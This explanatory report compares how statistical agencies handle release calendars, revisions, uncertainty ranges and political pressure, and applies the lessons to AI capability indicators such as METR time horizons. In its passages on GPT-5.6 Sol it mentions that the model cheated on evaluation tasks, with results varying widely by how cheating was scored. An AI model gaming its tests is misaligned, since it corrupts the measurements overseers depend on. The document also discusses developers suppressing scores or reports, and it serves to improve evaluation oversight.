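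A fixed release calendar prevents a publisher from holding back bad news until a convenient day. It also lets readers tell a late figure from one that nobody is producing. The UK's Office for National Statistics records any change to a release date. Its entry for a set of labour market data in October 2023 still gives the original date and time, 17 October at 7am, and the reason for the delay.

A calendar can also make a publisher release figures too early. *Real-Time Perceptions of Historical GDP Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the ONS used to publish its first estimate of quarterly GDP about 27 days after the quarter ended, using only 44% of the full sample. In 2018 it moved the release to about 40 days, when it has more data.

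METR does not publish results on a fixed schedule. This is reasonable for a small organisation, but it meant readers could not interpret the half-year gap before the November 2026 update. Developers release models at irregular times, so a monthly status list might work better than fixed dates for results. The list would mark each major model as measured, in testing, not planned, or tested without a reliable result.

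Publishers should also summarise their past revisions, so that readers know how large a revision is normal. In 2012 official figures showed that the UK had entered its second recession in quick succession, but by 2013 revisions had removed it. Galvão and Mitchell found that revisions to annual UK growth over three or four years often had a standard deviation above one percentage point, and tended to be larger around recessions. Readers who had known this in 2012 would have had good reason to doubt a small reported fall in output.

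### How well did the Bank of England's ranges hold?

Statistical agencies rarely publish a range for GDP, but the Bank of England began publishing ranges for its forecasts in the 1990s. Its "fan charts" surround the most likely path of inflation or growth with shaded bands that grow wider for dates further in the future. The Bank expected the outcome to fall inside the fan 90% of the time. It based the fan's width on its forecast errors over the previous ten years, and its policy committee then adjusted the width by judgement.

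The Bank of England's early fan charts held up fairly well one year ahead, but their bands were too wide at two years. *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* reports that 71% of growth outcomes and 82% of inflation outcomes fell inside two-year bands designed to contain 50%. In the short term, the growth bands were too narrow, mainly because statisticians later revised the GDP data, and the Bank widened them in 2005. Each of these comparisons had only 21 to 25 outcomes, and the forecasts overlapped in time, so luck could explain some of these discrepancies.

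From November 2007 the charts also included ranges for past growth. In February 2018, for example, the official estimate of growth over the year to the end of 2017 was 1.5%. The Bank's standard deviation of 1.1 points implied a 95% range of about −0.7% to 3.7%, so the Bank could not be sure the economy had grown.

Galvão and Mitchell checked how often the figure published three years after the first estimate fell inside the Bank's 68% range. They compared this with the result for a simple range based only on past revisions.

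| Age of the estimate | Inside the Bank's 68% range | Inside the range from past revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 68% | 61% |
| 6 quarters | 74% | 55% |
| 12 quarters | 97% | 87% |

The Bank's ranges were almost exactly right for new figures but much too wide for old ones, possibly because the Bank was also allowing for errors that revisions never remove, such as those from firms that don't answer surveys. The simple method did nearly as well for new figures, which is encouraging for AI evaluators because it needs only an archive, not expert judgement.

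Ranges based on past errors can still fail badly when conditions change. UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The Bank attributes about half of the error to energy prices that rose after the forecasts.

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended dropping the fan charts. He found that the committee's adjustments had little basis in data and gave a false sense of precision, and that the charts got little attention from the public and media. He suggested publishing the record of past errors and a few alternative scenarios instead. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift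 To Scenario Analysis* reported that the Bank said it would accept all his recommendations. In April 2026, during the Iran war, the Bank published three scenarios in place of a single forecast, according to Reuters (2026).

Bernanke's criticism was not mainly about accuracy. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fan charts had been well calibrated over about two decades, and the growth charts less so. Even an accurate range can be of little use if readers ignore it or can't see how the publisher chose it.

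AI evaluators can use a range for random errors, such as those from having few long tasks, and scenarios when the choice of method changes the whole result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three time horizons, one for each of three ways of scoring cheating, and endorsed none of them. A single range from 5 to 11,400 hours would not have shown that the results differed because of how cheating was scored.

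Evaluators should also check their ranges by retesting models with new tasks. If both tests are equally noisy, the second result should fall inside the first test's 95% range only about 83% of the time, because the second result also has error. An evaluator that expected 95% would wrongly conclude that its ranges were too narrow.

### When should a publisher withhold a figure?

A publisher should withhold a figure when it can't estimate how wrong the figure might be. If the figure is merely noisy, publishing a wide range is more useful than publishing nothing.

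The ONS faced this choice in 2023. Its Labour Force Survey, the source of the UK unemployment rate, had been losing respondents for years, and the problem became acute in the data collected for August. A smaller sample adds noise, which statisticians can calculate. But the people who stop answering may also differ from those who continue, and statisticians can't tell from the survey alone how much this affects the results.

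On 13 October, ONS announced in *Partial rescheduling of UK labour market statistics* (2023) that it would delay some of these statistics. On 24 October it published substitute estimates of employment, unemployment and inactivity without the usual survey figures. From the May to July period onwards, ONS extended the earlier survey levels using growth rates from payroll tax records and from the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. It labelled the results experimental.

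The Institute for Employment Studies' *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023) explains that the institute could not produce its usual analysis because it had only three figures and no data on different groups of people. The ONS also cancelled a release on households where nobody works, and gave the reason in the government's calendar entry for *Working and workless households in the UK*.

An AI evaluator could publish a substitute in the same way. Suppose the last reliable time horizon was 12 hours, and a new model scores five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the model with that horizon. If the time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, the evaluator could publish an experimental estimate of 24 hours. Such estimates have been wrong by a factor of two, so the evaluator should give them a different name from the measured series.

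Withholding a reading creates another problem when a policy depends on it. If safeguards are required only after a reading passes 24 hours, a developer benefits from having no reading. The policy should therefore specify what happens during a suspension. One option is to assume that capability has kept growing at the latest measured rate since the last reliable reading, so that the safeguards eventually take effect even without a new one.

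Repairing a series can take years. In September 2026 the ONS was still studying how changes in who responds had affected its estimates. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe early research linking survey answers to tax records, and recommend that users consult administrative data when assessing changes in employment.

Improvements to the survey have also distorted the series. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the survey implied that the number of employees had risen by 314,000 in a year, while payroll records implied a fall of 92,000. The ONS said the improvements had probably raised the survey's growth figures temporarily. Improving a measure can make estimates of change less accurate if the publisher compares the new figures directly with the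 old ones.

### Linking an old test to a new one

An evaluator that has run both versions of a test on the same models can fit a line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error

If β is 1, the new test multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. If β is above 1, it widens the differences between models, so progress looks faster even if the models are the same.

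In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) estimated this line for seven models that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with twice another's horizon on version 1.0 would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on version 1.1 (2^1.206).

If that slope held over the whole series, a doubling time of seven months on the old test would become 5.8 months on the new one. METR's published estimate fell from seven months to 4.2, so the change of test could explain about 1.2 months of the 2.8-month fall, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.0 months.

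The calculation treats the old horizons as exact, although they contain errors. Independent errors would pull the estimated slope towards zero, and errors common to both versions would pull it towards 1. Either kind of error would make the estimate of 1.206 too low, so the real distortion may be larger.

Seven models are too few to settle the question. Costa calculates that a study of seven would have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if the slope differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 common models, assuming the same noise and the same spread of scores. Fewer would be needed if their old scores were more spread out, because doubling the spread improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of models. The evaluator should therefore include weak, middling and strong models instead of only the newest.

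The choice of scale matters too. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 using log odds, 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using the logarithms of those percentages. Because the same results can appear to show no distortion or a large one depending on the scale, an evaluator should choose the scale before seeing them.

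An evaluator should keep a fixed set of open-weight models to link scores on the old and new versions of a test. Outsiders can no longer test a closed model once its developer withdraws it, but an evaluator can store an open model's weights and run them on every future test. The evaluator still needs to run the strongest closed models on both versions while they are available, or the link will not cover the top of the scale.

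### How much of the public record fits together?

Linking was one part of Costa's audit, which covered public evidence up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that he could not do so without strong extra assumptions. He then recorded 144 dated events from 27 sources: 62 model releases, 62 test results and 20 other events, such as corrections and changes of method. The 62 models were only a selection of those released.

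A forecast that predicts capability from training compute needs models for which both figures are public. Costa found only seven.

| Models in the sample | Compute estimate | METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The evidence is thinnest for the newest and strongest models because none of the closed models from 2026 had a public compute estimate. The zero for open-weight models is partly due to which models Costa selected, since METR has measured several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its log. A few more open models with both figures would help, but they would not show how compute relates to capability in the closed models.

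Costa also found that, leaving out model releases, 52 of the 71 quantitative events in the record (73.2%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Only six of the 71 were in peer-reviewed publications. The events came from 16 sources, but Costa measured their concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share, which gave 0.542. That is equivalent to 1/0.542, or about 1.85, equally large sources.

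The 52 events are probably the 50% and 80% horizons of the 26 models. METR calculates both from the same attempts, so counting each model once would be fairer, and METR's share would then be 26 of 45, or 58%. That is still a heavy dependence on one set of tasks and one scoring method. Averaging 26 results won't remove any error in METR's method that affects every model, and only a second programme that tests the same models would reveal it.

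Costa's audit supports requiring forecasts to list the test version, the models that link it to earlier versions, and the number of independent sources behind the forecast. His sample can't show what share of the whole field's evidence comes from METR, and developers' private records may be much more complete. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose detailed records made the audit possible, or conclude that forecasting is hopeless.

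### What happens when a number has consequences

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. He was writing about British attempts to control the money supply, but his observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any number with penalties or rewards attached.

A safety threshold gives developers a reason to seek low scores. A developer could get one without falsifying anything, for example by giving the model less computing time or weaker tools, or by repeating the test and choosing the lowest result. Suppose a single reading has a 10% chance of being too low by more than the safety buffer. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest, that chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and most of the safety margin is lost.

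In marketing, developers benefit from high scores instead, and Donahue found that they overstate their results slightly on average. A developer might therefore present the same model as stronger to customers than to a regulator. Evaluators can reduce both problems by registering the settings and number of attempts in advance and publishing every completed run.

Incident counts reward companies for reporting fewer incidents. A company can halve its count by preventing half of the harm or by recording half as much of it, and recording less is the less expensive option. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies avoid detailed records because people who sue them could obtain those records in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar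 lawsuits were pending.

Legal duties to report help only if concealment costs more than reporting. Suppose regulators discover one in ten unreported incidents and fine the company $1 million for each, the most that California's SB-53 allows per violation. The expected fine is $100,000, so a company that thinks only about money would conceal any incident if reporting it would cost more than that in lawsuits or lost business. Regulators can change this by looking for unreported cases, raising the fine, or limiting how others can use a report in court.

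McGregor favours an approach closer to aviation's, where people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them. He recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, for which they already have reporting systems and political support. Starting there would produce useful data sooner, but a count of security incidents would exclude most of the harms in his database.

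### Pressure on statisticians

Greece's deficit figures show the risk of letting a government produce the number that others use to judge it. To join the euro, a country had to keep its budget deficit within 3% of GDP. Greece joined in 2001. In 2004 a review with Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, found that the deficit had been above 3% in 1999, the year used to assess its entry.

The problem returned in 2009. That spring the Greek government expected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year. In October a new government raised the figure to 12.5%, and by late 2010 the official estimate was 15.4%. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed poor statistical procedures and political interference. By then investors had begun to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, and in May 2010 the country needed an international rescue.

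Andreas Georgiou, who took charge of a new Greek statistical agency in August 2010, produced the corrected figure of 15.4%, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors nevertheless accused him of inflating the deficit, and the law meant to make the agency independent did not protect him. In 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for publishing the figure without first getting his board's approval, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

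US President Donald Trump treated ordinary revisions to jobs data as evidence of fraud. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates of new jobs from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

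The bureau routinely revises each month's figure twice as more employers reply. The cuts of 125,000 and 133,000 were large, but the standard deviation of employment revisions since 2000 was 106,000 in Lubik and Titcomb's figures, and consecutive revisions tend to go the same way. The published revision history did not stop the president, but it let everyone else see that the changes were not proof of manipulation.

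Punishing revisions also discourages statisticians from making them. An AI evaluator that expects criticism for a correction like METR's in March might leave a mistake in place, and its figures would then look more stable while being less accurate.

### Who should produce AI indicators?

Developers can measure their models first and in the most detail, but a bad result harms them. Outside evaluators have less of a conflict of interest but depend on developers for access.

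METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer can have over what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

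Letting developers veto publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 models, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Readers then see 90 reports, and 10 of them (11%, rather than 20%) describe a serious problem. A public list that records each evaluation when it starts would at least show that ten reports were missing.

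Contracts could let a developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and let the evaluator say where the developer removed material. METR's October study of Anthropic came close to this, although readers still had to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

A government body can demand access by law and is better placed than a nonprofit to collect confidential incident reports. But the Greek and American cases show the danger of relying on a government body alone. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may prefer figures that show low risk, much as the Greek government preferred figures that showed a low deficit.

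The safest arrangement is for at least two producers with different funders to test some of the same models with different tasks. One could be a public agency with a legal right of access and the other a nonprofit or university. Neither should decide what happens when an indicator passes a threshold, because that would give it a stake in the result. Developers' own figures can serve as early warnings between outside tests, but a company should not be able to use them to override a worse outside result.

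### A specification for an AI indicator

| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Define what the figure measures and for whom | A company could read METR's "12 hours" as 12 hours of its own engineers' work |
| For incidents, give exposure and both the event date and the date added | Recent months looked quiet because editors had not yet added their incidents |
| Archive every published value with its date, test version and reason for change | Orphanides had to reconstruct past data from old documents |
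| Publish a monthly status list of models | METR added no horizons for half a year in 2026, and readers could not tell what this meant |
| Announce changes of method in advance and run both versions on about 30 common models, from weak to strong | METR's change of test may have made progress look faster |
| Publish the size and direction of past revisions | A US president presented ordinary revisions as fraud |
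| Give a range, report how often past ranges held, and list the errors it omits | The Bank of England's short-term growth ranges were too narrow because they allowed too little for revisions |
| Show the result under each defensible scoring method | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating |
| Set rules for suspending a figure, including a substitute and what policy should assume | The UK lost most of its labour market detail in October 2023 |
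| Register tests in advance and publish every completed run | A company could report the lowest of five results |
| Have a second producer test some of the same models | One programme supplied 73% of the quantitative evidence in Costa's audit |
| Give neither developers nor ministers a veto over conclusions | OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's findings, and politicians interfered with Greece's deficit figures |

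An evaluator with little money should start with the archive and the register of tests. Both are cheap, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. Running 30 models on two versions of a test costs far more, but the evaluator can spread that work over several years if it keeps the old tasks and still has access to the models.
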